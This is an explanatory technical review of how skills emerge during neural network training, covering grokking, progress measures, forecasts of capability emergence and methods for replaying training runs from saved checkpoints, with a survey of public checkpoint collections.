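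Their task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

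The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It gave each possible answer c a score close to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

added up over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the total is 5 if the five waves count equally. One wave would not be enough. An answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 on the k = 14 wave, almost a tie, but only 1.4 on all five together. When the researchers removed all the other waves from the network's output, its loss fell by 70 percent, and removing any of the five made it much worse.

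Nanda and colleagues turned these checks into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five waves remain. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those waves are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The network memorized the training examples until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the wave method. The test loss dropped only after that, while weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the remaining memorized answers.

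So the jump in test accuracy had a long hidden history. But nobody could have computed restricted loss during the original run, because it requires knowing which waves the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also said they could not predict when the jump would come. Their measures tracked how much of the method the network had built, not a rise in potential. The potential was probably close to 100 percent from the start, since networks trained this way consistently grokked.

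*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains more fully how two-layer networks learn this task. It also divides grokking into three stages, with weight decay pruning the unneeded waves. Other networks may grok for other reasons. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple setting where grokking occurs without it, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. The measures are also specific to their tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one wave-based measure tracked progress on modular addition and a different one tracked multiplication.

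Much of this may not carry over to language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

### Searching blindly or making progress

A flat loss curve could also mean that the network is searching at random until it gets lucky. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested this on a problem that seems solvable only by random search. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k values are multiplied. With n = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 possibilities, and a guess that gets three of the four right predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

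If the networks learned by random search, they would have the same small chance of success at every step, as in the rare-mutation explanation for growth on citrate, and some runs would succeed almost immediately. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. They also trained networks from the same starting weights on different random batches of data, and found that the time to success depended mostly on the starting weights. The timing was therefore largely settled before the first step, which is dependence on initial conditions rather than path dependence.

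The network can make progress because the gradient faintly indicates which inputs are relevant. For example, a neuron might weigh all its inputs equally and be active when at least half of them are +1. The gradient for the weight on input xᵢ then depends on the average of the label times xᵢ over the cases in which the neuron is active. If xᵢ is relevant, it cancels out of the label and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. Otherwise, the result is a product of k + 1 inputs. The neuron's activity is more strongly correlated with the shorter product, at least when k is even, so the relevant weights get a slightly larger gradient.

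Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. In this simple case it shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so it is tiny for long inputs, but it favours the same weights at every step. In their experiments the gap tended to grow during training. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently in networks trained on noise. For an idealized network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49 percent for nearly all the time before success, while guessing gives 50 percent.

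### From toy problems to language models

More recent work has looked for hidden progress in attention, since Baherwani and colleagues found that missing attention patterns held back several skills in Pythia. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, a task for which the right attention pattern is known. They measured progress by the share of attention that went to the right positions. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell.

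The researchers then altered the attention during training. Multiplying it by ten at the right positions shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. Starting with fully trained attention weights removed most of the plateau, but starting with fully trained versions of the later layers did not.

During the plateau, the network also tended to repeat the same output token, and its internal states at different positions became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu found both signs early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo. Researchers can detect these signs without knowing the task, but for the same reason the signs don't indicate which skill will emerge.

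A measure from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings do the same thing, has a similar strength and weakness. Its local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is to change the weights without raising the loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, roughly,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

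Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1, but divides it by about 1,000 if λ is 10. A low λ therefore means many nearby settings work almost equally well, and the network is effectively simpler than its number of weights suggests.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked estimates of λ in a language model and found changes that divided its training into five stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes these stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Next it developed the two kinds of head involved in copying. Heads that attend to the previous token came first, followed by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The researchers could not work out what mainly changed in the fifth stage. Estimates of λ can therefore reveal a change even when nobody knows what to look for, but they do not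 identify what changed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, adds that researchers have matched changes in λ to known events only after training. Nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition. The review also describes a version of λ for single attention heads that led researchers to a previously undocumented circuit, but so far only in toy models.

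### Changing the preparation to see what follows

A quantity that changes before a skill appears may, like a hitchhiking mutation, play no part in producing it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the quantity and see whether the skill develops differently.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In trained BERT models, some attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often a head's strongest link from a word led to the word it grammatically depends on. To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair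 right if it rates the correct sentence as more likely, so guessing would score 50 percent.

In all three plotted runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure formed abruptly at the start of this drop, and the grammar score began rising sharply later. This order suggests a connection, but among 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with more of the structure were no better at predicting missing words.

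Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention structure | Loss on missing words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

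When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred. The models still scored well above 50 percent, so they must have had some other way to judge grammar. Encouraging the structure did not raise the final grammar score and made the models worse at predicting words. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of the structure and gains nothing from more. That would also explain why natural differences between seeds did not matter.

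The runs with temporary suppression test potentiation better than those with permanent suppression. Under permanent suppression, the penalty was still in force at the end, so the models may simply have been unable to use a component they needed at that moment. Once a temporary penalty is lifted, the run has the same training objective as a normal run and differs from it only in its earlier training.

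Suppressing the structure affected the models even after the penalty was lifted. After a brief suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the models predicted words slightly better, although this advantage faded with longer training. Around step 6,000, models still under the penalty began to adopt another strategy. If the penalty was lifted after that point, the structure formed later and more weakly, and after long enough suppression there was no jump at all. Models performed worst when the penalty was lifted during the change of strategy.

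This is much better evidence of potentiation than the order of the two curves, because it compares what happens with and without the earlier change. But the researchers ran only three seeds per setting, and they compared average scores instead of counting how many runs acquired the ability. They also acknowledge that the penalty may have affected something closely related to the attention structure rather than the structure itself.

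Olsson and colleagues had earlier made the opposite intervention, building a missing step into the network. They changed the design of a transformer so that each head could use information about the previous token without learning how. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

An intervention can also show that a change is necessary but not sufficient. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) found that, in grokking, the loss surface becomes sharply curved 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalizes. Blocking the movement of the weights associated with this curvature prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

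### Preparation that looks nothing like the skill

A progress measure tracks part of a trait as it forms, but a potentiating event need not resemble the trait at all. When the *gltA* mutation spread in Lenski's bacteria, for example, a biologist who monitored only the citrate transporter gene would have seen no change. Measuring restricted loss or the share of attention on the right positions is like monitoring the transporter gene, because each tracks a known component of the finished skill.

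The syntactic attention structure is probably part of how BERT handles grammar, so the 3,000 steps in which the model could not build it are a better example of preparation that does not resemble the result. Those steps made the structure form sooner afterwards.

Potential can also fall without any visible sign. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) trained language models on plain text for varying lengths of time before adding the passages of repeated tokens that teach a particular skill. The longer the delay, the longer the models took to learn the skill, and past a certain point they did not learn it at all within the time allowed. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out text kept falling smoothly. A test for the skill would not have revealed the decline either, because the models that could still learn it and those that could not both lacked it.

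Dong traced the problem to attention heads that had become fixed on patterns in the plain text. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to learn in six of six models, while resetting the weights that determine what information they pass on restored it in none of six. The older models resemble the clones that Leon and colleagues call anti-potentiated, because in both cases ordinary improvement at one task had prevented improvement at another.

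### Forecasts made in advance

Most evidence that internal changes precede a new skill is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure to fit it, and then apply that measure to old checkpoints. To work as a warning, a measure has to predict the skill before the outcome is known, without giving false alarms when the skill never appears.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, met both requirements for one skill, copying with induction heads. He trained 30 small transformers with different seeds on an artificial language and raised an alarm when a previous-token head began to form. The skill appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm, between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The best rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only 50 steps of warning.

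Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 with a new language. But halving the learning rate, the size of each training step, more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule worked better. The alarm came about 84 percent of the way to the step where the skill appeared, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the skill would be expected around step 5,950. This rule held in all five runs of a further test.

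To check for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not acquire the skill, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. At first, none of them triggered the alarm. He then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, and the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Their potential was zero throughout, but the progress measure rose because the head helped with ordinary prediction. He eliminated the false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying, but this delays the alarm until the skill has begun to appear.

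The previous-token head may itself appear without warning. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of how a single attention layer learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the layer switched abruptly from spreading its attention evenly to copying once the training set reached about 300 sequences. With linear attention, a simplified kind, the pattern emerged gradually. This may partly explain the gradual progress in Gopalani and Hu's main experiments, which used linear attention, although they report similar results with softmax.

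Lavie and colleagues conclude that there may be fundamental limits to what anyone can monitor. However, the jump they describe appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, and their theory describes which solution the data favour, not how training reaches it. A single network could still show signs of change during training.

Other forecasts also depend on knowing the skill in advance. Dong used previous-token heads to predict when induction would appear in six models not used to fit the rule, with a median error of 5 percent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) comes closer to predicting something new. It compares tasks by their function vectors, which summarize a model's internal activity on examples of a task, and finds that tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves. The researchers used this to predict the curves for combinations of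 simpler tasks without testing the model on those combinations, but they still had to choose the tasks and supply examples.

None of these methods has predicted a skill that nobody had thought to look for. Howe tried a more general measure, which required no knowledge of the right answers, on grokking. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a follow-up test it raised false alarms on new networks that never generalized. It had mostly been detecting the changes he had made to the training procedure.

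## How to replay a training run from its checkpoints

A progress measure can rise in a network that will never learn the skill, as it did in Howe's false alarms. Replays avoid this problem because they count how often the skill appears. Ferguson and Lalejini divide a replay experiment into five steps: choose an outcome and a population that produced it, save the population's state at several points, restart evolution many times from each point, measure how each restart turns out, and look for the points where the success rate changed. They wrote for people who evolve computer programs, but every step has a counterpart in training.

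### Choosing an outcome and a run

The same test must be able to detect the outcome in every copy of the model by a fixed step. For example, "answers at least 60 of these 100 questions correctly at step 143,000" is specific enough, but "good at chemistry" is too vague. If the outcome is a capability, the researcher should also fix how much prompting, tool use or light training each copy gets. Otherwise a copy that has the capability but declines to answer would count as a failure.

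Blount's team chose its population after citrate users unexpectedly appeared in it, and the earlier generations were already in the freezer. With small networks, researchers can instead train many runs and replay those in which the outcome appeared. A developer who has trained one large model is in a similar position to Blount's team, but has no equivalent of the eleven other populations that showed citrate use was rare. To find out whether the model's skill was rare or bound to appear, the developer would have to train new runs from the start.

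A large run may also include branches of training that its developers discarded. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. The developers sometimes resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and discarded what had followed. In the first phase of pretraining, 69 percent of the loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) happened on branches they later discarded. Anyone who replays such a run has to know which checkpoints led to the finished model. The discarded branches are worth keeping because each one shows another way training continued from a shared checkpoint, but they are not a random sample of the possible continuations.

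### Saving the whole state

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the ways in which a training run carries its past forward. By their definition, training has memory if

P(next update | weights, batch, history) ≠ P(next update | weights, batch)

The two sides become equal once the recorded state includes everything that carries over from one step to the next:

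| Part of the state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Optimizer's running averages | The first steps have the wrong size and direction |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Steps may have the wrong size for the rest of the replay |
| Position in the data | The model rereads old text or skips some |
| Random-number states | The replay cannot reproduce the original run exactly |
| Other running quantities, such as a smoothed copy of the weights | Any calculation that uses them changes |

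Restoring only the weights of a model trained with AdamW resets the averages m and v to zero. AdamW compensates at the first step by dividing them by 0.1 and 0.05. The corrected m is then g and the corrected v is g², so m/√v is +1 or −1 for every weight, however small its gradient. In the middle of a run, many gradients change sign from batch to batch and largely cancel out in m. If a weight's gradients were pure noise, m/√v would typically be about √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23, in size, so the first step after the restart would move that weight more than four times as far as usual.

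The averages themselves soon recover. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give the half-life of a past gradient's influence as

h = ln 0.5 / ln β

where β is the share of the old average that survives each step. With the settings above, h is 6.6 steps for m and 13.5 for v. Some optimizers use a β of 0.999, which gives 693 steps. But by the time the averages have recovered, the weights are somewhere else, and every later step starts from there.

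An error in the learning-rate schedule can last much longer. The schedule usually raises the learning rate briefly at the start and then lowers it, so a replay that restarts the schedule may take steps that are too large until the replay ends. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on training speech-recognition models, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000. The restart may restore the optimizer, the schedule or the place in the data differently.

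Some evidence suggests that optimizer errors matter little on average. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), researchers rewrote the weights of a 31-million-parameter language model without changing its outputs. In some runs they converted the AdamW averages to match the new weights, and in others they left the averages out of date. After further training, the average perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) was 23.96 either way, compared with 23.90 for unaltered models. But a replay experiment usually concerns a rare outcome, whose probability could change without visibly affecting the average loss.

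Full checkpoints are large, mostly because they include the optimizer's state, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out. For a model with 32 billion weights, storing only the weights at two bytes each takes 64 gigabytes. A full checkpoint that stores each weight and the optimizer's two averages for it at four bytes apiece takes 384 gigabytes, six times as much. At that size, 154 checkpoints, the number *PolyPythias* saved with its much smaller models, would take about 59 terabytes.

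Ferguson and Lalejini suggest doing all runs once without detailed records, then repeating the interesting ones from their original seeds while saving the full state. They advise against saving only a sample of a population, because sampling has biased the results of replays. Repeating a run works only if the repeat matches the original exactly, which is harder to achieve in training than in their system.

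### Restarting without changing anything

The first replay from a checkpoint should use the original settings, to check that the checkpoint is complete. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, a study of reinforcement learning. When they repeated a run with the same settings on the same type of processor, the results matched to the last bit in all five attempts. On another type of processor, the model's answers differed from the first training step onward.

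Rounding can make a replay differ from the original run. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same calculation can give slightly different results, and further training can amplify the difference. In *From Acting to Learning* (2026), researchers retrained four models once each, using the original seeds, recipe and physical processors. None ended up with the same weights as before.

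Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, exactly replayed the training of models with up to 2.8 billion weights. He used a single processor, with settings that force a fixed order of calculation, and reset the random-number generators before every small batch. For each batch, he logged which examples it contained, its seed, its learning rate and whether it completed an optimizer step. The log takes only 32 bytes per batch, plus the list of examples, but it has to be kept from the start of training because there is generally no way to reconstruct it afterwards for a model trained in the ordinary way.

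Measuring potential does not require exact replay. The replays are supposed to differ, and rounding errors only add another source of randomness, which the original run also had. Exact replay matters for checking that a checkpoint is complete, and for repeating a stretch of the original run to save checkpoints more often.

### Varying the future

Once the check succeeds, the researcher restarts training from each checkpoint many times, with different random choices each time. In reinforcement learning, this randomness comes from the model sampling its own answers. Feng and colleagues restored the weights, optimizer, schedule and random-number states, kept the order of the questions fixed, and changed only the randomness in future answers. They ran ten continuations from each of eight checkpoints.

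Pretraining usually has no such sampling, so the natural thing to vary is the order of the text the model has not yet read. Reshuffling only that text ensures that each replay covers the same documents as the original run. If the original run read each document once, drawing afresh from the whole collection would repeat some documents and miss others. If the developer deliberately put certain material at the end, the reshuffling has to stay within each stage.

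A potential can be interpreted only if we know which source of chance varied between replays. Reshuffling all the remaining text may allow more to change than sampling new answers to the same questions, so the two could give different potentials from similar checkpoints. Everything else should stay the same, including the final step, so a replay from step 100,000 of a 143,000-step run lasts 43,000 steps.

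Researchers give every replay the same test once it finishes. Feng and colleagues judged each of their main models on 480 answers, 24 for each of 20 prompts, using a detector they had fixed before the runs. Because a model's answers all come from one run, they count as one result, and ten replays give ten results however many questions each model answers. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the run as the unit of analysis. Researchers can also compare the full distribution of final scores instead of counting successes, which uses more of the information and does not depend on a pass mark.

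### How many replays are enough?

If the potential is p, the chance that n independent replays all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest potential that is still compatible with no successes at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Replays, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible potential |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Five failures are therefore almost no evidence that a dangerous skill was unlikely. Estimates in the middle of the range are just as rough, since five successes in ten replays are compatible with any potential from about 19 to 81 percent.

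Comparing two checkpoints is harder still. Suppose two of ten replays succeed from one checkpoint and seven of ten from the next. If the potential had not changed, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent requires about 60 replays from each checkpoint. Blount's test, which reassigned the successes at random among all the starting points, makes better use of a few replays because it checks only whether successes tend to come from later starting points. It can show that potential rose, but not between which starting points.

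### Cost, and a cheaper search

A replay from a point at fraction f of the way through training costs 1 − f of a full run. With n replays from each starting point, the total cost in full runs is

n × [(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + …]

One replay from the middle of each tenth of the run takes as much compute in total as 5 full runs, so ten replays from each point take as much as 50. For the larger Olmo 3 model, at $2.75 million a run, that would cost about $138 million. If the outcome is a skill that never disappears once learned, a replay can stop as soon as the skill appears.

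Ferguson and Lalejini recommend starting with widely spaced points and then looking more closely wherever potential changed. If a run has 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, ten replays from every checkpoint would take about as much compute as 500 full runs. Ten replays from each of five points, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the way through, would take as much as 25. If potential rises between 50 and 70 percent, the researcher can test the midpoint of that stretch, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the rise, and so on. Five of these rounds narrow the rise to a single checkpoint interval. Each round takes as much compute as three to five full runs, which brings the total to between 40 and 50.

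With ten replays per point, chance can send this search into the wrong half, so it makes sense to add replays when a comparison is close. The search can also miss a temporary rise. If potential climbs from 10 to 60 percent just after the halfway point and is back at 10 percent by the 70 percent mark, both measured points look the same and nobody searches between them. Such a reversal happened in one of the Avida lineages that evolved learning.

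Missing a rise of this kind matters if the aim is to find out how close a run came to a dangerous skill. As a precaution, researchers can reserve some replays for randomly chosen checkpoints in stretches that look flat. They can also use progress measures to choose where to look, since these take much less compute than replays.

### Engineered replays

Locating a rise in potential does not identify its cause. Suppose that between two checkpoints a model was trained on a block of chemistry text, the learning rate fell, and potential rose from 10 to 60 percent. Ordinary replays cannot separate the effects of the two changes, so the researcher needs engineered replays. These start from a state that never occurred or run under altered conditions. The researcher could return to the earlier checkpoint and run four sets: with both changes, with only the chemistry text, with only the lower learning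 rate, and with neither. If potential rises only in the first set, the rise depended on both changes.

It is hard to remove text from a training run without changing anything else. Deleting the chemistry documents moves every later document into a different batch and may also reduce the number of steps. Abdullah X keeps each deleted example's place in the batch, fills it with dummy text and gives that text no weight in the loss. The loss also has to be a sum over examples, because in an average the remaining examples would count for more. Even so, the model learns from less text than before. Replacing the chemistry with ordinary text of the same length avoids that, but the comparison is then between chemistry and other text, rather than between chemistry and no text.

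Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose testing whether batch order matters by starting two copies of the model from the same full checkpoint. Both copies train on the same recorded batches, one in the original order and the other in a new order, and then continue normally. They use the same design to test the optimizer's influence, except that the only difference is that one copy has the optimizer's averages erased.

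Developers already use engineered replays to deal with loss spikes, though they usually don't call them that. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's developers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM. Each time, they restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers tried a similar remedy on other models, skipping any batch with an unusually high loss and restoring an earlier optimizer state. The spikes returned later, and the researchers concluded that the instability lay in the weights and the optimizer's state rather than in individual batches, which they could not have learned from a single successful restart.

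Other experiments change the training that follows a checkpoint. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) restored the same full state and then either continued training as before or alternated between training the last layer and training the rest of the network. For one kind of low-precision network, continuing as before met the paper's standard in one of five seeds, while alternating met it in all five. Longer ordinary training did no better, so extra training time alone does not explain the difference.

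*Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes replays of small language models in which the researchers paused updates to the weights and optimizer, then measured when a capability formed. They also ran control replays in which they changed only the limit on gradient size. Such controls are important because almost any interference might delay a skill a little.

A transplant moves part of one checkpoint into another. *LLMTailor* (2026) presents a tool for assembling a checkpoint from the layers of several others, along with the matching optimizer states, so that training can resume from it. The tool is meant to make checkpointing more efficient, but researchers could also use it to put a layer from after a rise in potential into a checkpoint from before it. If replays from the hybrid succeed more often than replays from the original earlier checkpoint, the layer probably carries some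 of the preparation. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the layer may depend on others that changed at the same time. Transplanting a different layer, or the same layer from an unsuccessful run, would show how much the operation itself disturbs the model.

Researchers can reduce noise by pairing the replays, so that each altered copy trains on the same future batches and uses the same random numbers as an unaltered one. This helps most over short periods, before small differences grow. Ferguson and Lalejini strongly recommend running ordinary replays alongside altered ones. The alteration may still matter even if the two sets show no significant difference, so Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest stating in advance the largest effect that would count as negligible, then testing whether the data rule out a larger one.

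### What replays cannot do

Full-length replays from the latest checkpoint would finish no sooner than the run itself, even with enough processors to run them all at once, so they cannot give early warning for that run. Developers can still use them to learn which early signs preceded a rise in potential, and could look for those signs in the next run.

The method also needs an outcome that has occurred at least once. If every replay from every checkpoint fails, the measured potential is always zero, and the experiment can't locate a change in it. A researcher could study a weaker version of the skill instead, but Ferguson and Lalejini warn that potential for a better score may not indicate potential for full success.

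They also consider it an open question whether an event that raises potential in one population would do so in others. A researcher could test this directly in training by taking a block of text that raised the potential in one run and using engineered replays to add it to runs with other seeds.

Most researchers won't be able to afford to replay a large model's whole training. They could replay small models hundreds of times instead, but a small model's potential for a skill may be a poor guide to a large model's, especially if the small model can barely learn the skill.

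Short continuations work at any size. Ten replays from each of ten checkpoints, each lasting 5 percent of the original run, use as much compute as five full runs. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used this approach on small networks learning modular addition. He continued each of 114 checkpoints three times, with and without a temporary tripling of weight decay, and compared the test loss 500 steps later. The response to the change was highly reproducible after 500 steps and less so later. He chose loss because most of the networks had accuracy still close to zero or already close to perfect, which would have hidden the effect.

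A short continuation measures the chance that a skill appears soon, not by the end of training. It will miss a change that takes longer to have an effect, and if it starts early, it won't reach the low learning rates often used at the end.

Replaying only the fine-tuning also saves money. Feng and colleagues restarted their 300-step runs from steps 150 and 240. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the stages after pretraining and its follow-ups took about nine of the 56 days, so ten replays from each of ten points in those stages would cost about $22 million instead of $138 million. However, these replays would all build on the same pretrained model. If pretraining had already made a skill nearly certain, every replay would succeed, and the experiment would miss the event that made the skill so likely.

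### Public checkpoints

Outsiders can replay only what developers have released. These are the main public collections of language models with intermediate checkpoints or several seeds, as of 2026:

| Collection | Released runs | Checkpoints | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, including *PolyPythias* | Up to 12 billion weights; ten seeds for each size up to 410 million | 154 per run | Mostly 1,000 steps apart; one seed for each larger size |
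| GPT-2 small and medium | Five seeds for each of two sizes | 600 per run | One medium run has a known fault |
| MultiBERTs | 25 seeds of one BERT model | 28 for each of five runs | Only final weights for the other 20 |
| OLMo 2 | Sizes include 1, 7 and 13 billion weights | Throughout pretraining | No set of repeated seeds |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion weights | Throughout every stage | No set of repeated seeds |
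| Amber and Crystal | One model each, with 7 billion weights | Throughout pretraining | Different training data, so they are not repeats |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion weights | From each major stage | Too few points to locate a change within a stage |

van der Wal and colleagues also released the text for each *PolyPythias* run in its shuffled order, which makes those runs the best starting point for replays with several seeds. Their seeds change the initial weights and the batches together, however. They mention ten runs of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model as well, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

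OLMo 2 has closely spaced checkpoints from early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of them from the smallest OLMo 2 model, one for every thousand steps up to step 36,000. Ettinger and colleagues released the tokens actually used in each stage of Olmo 3's base training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists weights, data mixtures, settings and code for every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

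An exact replay needs the weights, the optimizer's averages, the random-number states, and the original hardware and software. Public checkpoints often contain only the weights, though researchers have also loaded the AdamW optimizer's averages from at least one OLMo 2 checkpoint. Weights alone are enough for many studies. For example, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) used Pythia's stored weights to test how well recent weight changes predict the next one. Pythia was trained in a low-precision number format with a known problem, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran the models in higher precision. An exact replay would have to use the original format.

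If the averages are missing but the data order is public, a researcher could approximate them by holding the weights fixed, computing gradients on the hundred or so batches before the checkpoint, and building up m and v from those gradients. The averages only summarize recent gradients, and with β at 0.95, gradients from earlier batches contribute less than 1 percent of v. A β of 0.999 would require thousands of batches. The result is inexact because the real weights were changing during those batches, but replays could start from a reasonable state. If the researcher logs everything from that point on, later replays of the new run can be exact. Abdullah X worked this way, continuing to train public Pythia and Llama models under his own recording system.

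## What replayed and branched training runs have shown

For years, researchers have been copying checkpoints and training the copies separately, mostly to see how similar the finished networks are. This takes only two or three continuations, so it needs much less compute than measuring potential, or how likely a skill is to appear. It is also less informative about abilities, because two networks can have very different weights and do the same things.

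### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps and made two copies. They then trained each copy to the end with its own data order and its own random alterations of the images. Like Blount's replays, this restarts one history from several points with fresh randomness. But instead of counting how often an outcome recurred, the researchers asked whether the two copies ended up in the same region of weight space. If the finished copies have weights W₁ and W₂, every point on the straight line between them,

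W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

is itself a network that can be tested. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 networks along each line and compared the highest error with the average error of the two ends. If the difference was below two percentage points, they called the checkpoint stable and the two copies linearly connected.

For every network except a small one for recognising handwritten digits, copies split before the first step ended up in separate regions, and somewhere along the line between them the error was as high as for random guessing. Copies split later were linearly connected. ResNet-20, a small network for classifying photographs, became stable after about 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, or 3 percent of training. The larger ResNet-50 took 20 percent of its training.

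Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, the researchers trained the copies of two networks for a full-length run after the split, no matter when it occurred, and got results indistinguishable from the original ones.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network, slightly altered the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches, so that chance played no part after the alteration. This corresponds to Gould's other version of the replay, in which someone changes an early event and lets the tape run on. At the start of ResNet-20's training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies into separate regions. The same alterations had much less effect 0.5 percent of the way through training, and halfway through, only very large ones, about a tenth the size of the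 starting weights, had any effect. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial rise in the learning rate reduced the early sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

Both experiments suggest that chance early in training has an outsized influence on where an image classifier ends up, but they do not show that its abilities are fixed early. These networks trained on the same images many times, so both copies kept training on the same material after the split. A language model trains on most of its text only once, and the text that matters for a particular skill may come late.

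### Different weights, same abilities

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, and moving their connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings, so two networks can be far apart in weight space and still behave identically.

Kwok and colleagues therefore used four measures of divergence:

- the distance between the two sets of weights
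- the rise in loss along the line between them
- the same rise after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's
- the similarity of the activity inside the two networks

Reordering the neurons did not lower the rise in loss, and the internal activity differed too, so the copies had probably learned to process images differently. Averaging the outputs of two copies also worked better when the copies were more dissimilar, as expected if they made different mistakes. But the researchers had chosen the training length so that the networks reached similar accuracy. Finding two copies in separate regions of weight space is therefore not evidence that one has a skill the other lacks.

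A linear connection also doesn't show that two copies have the same skills. If one test question in a thousand requires a skill that only one copy has, that skill can make their error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, which falls within Frankle and colleagues' two-point margin.

### Training on the same material in a different order

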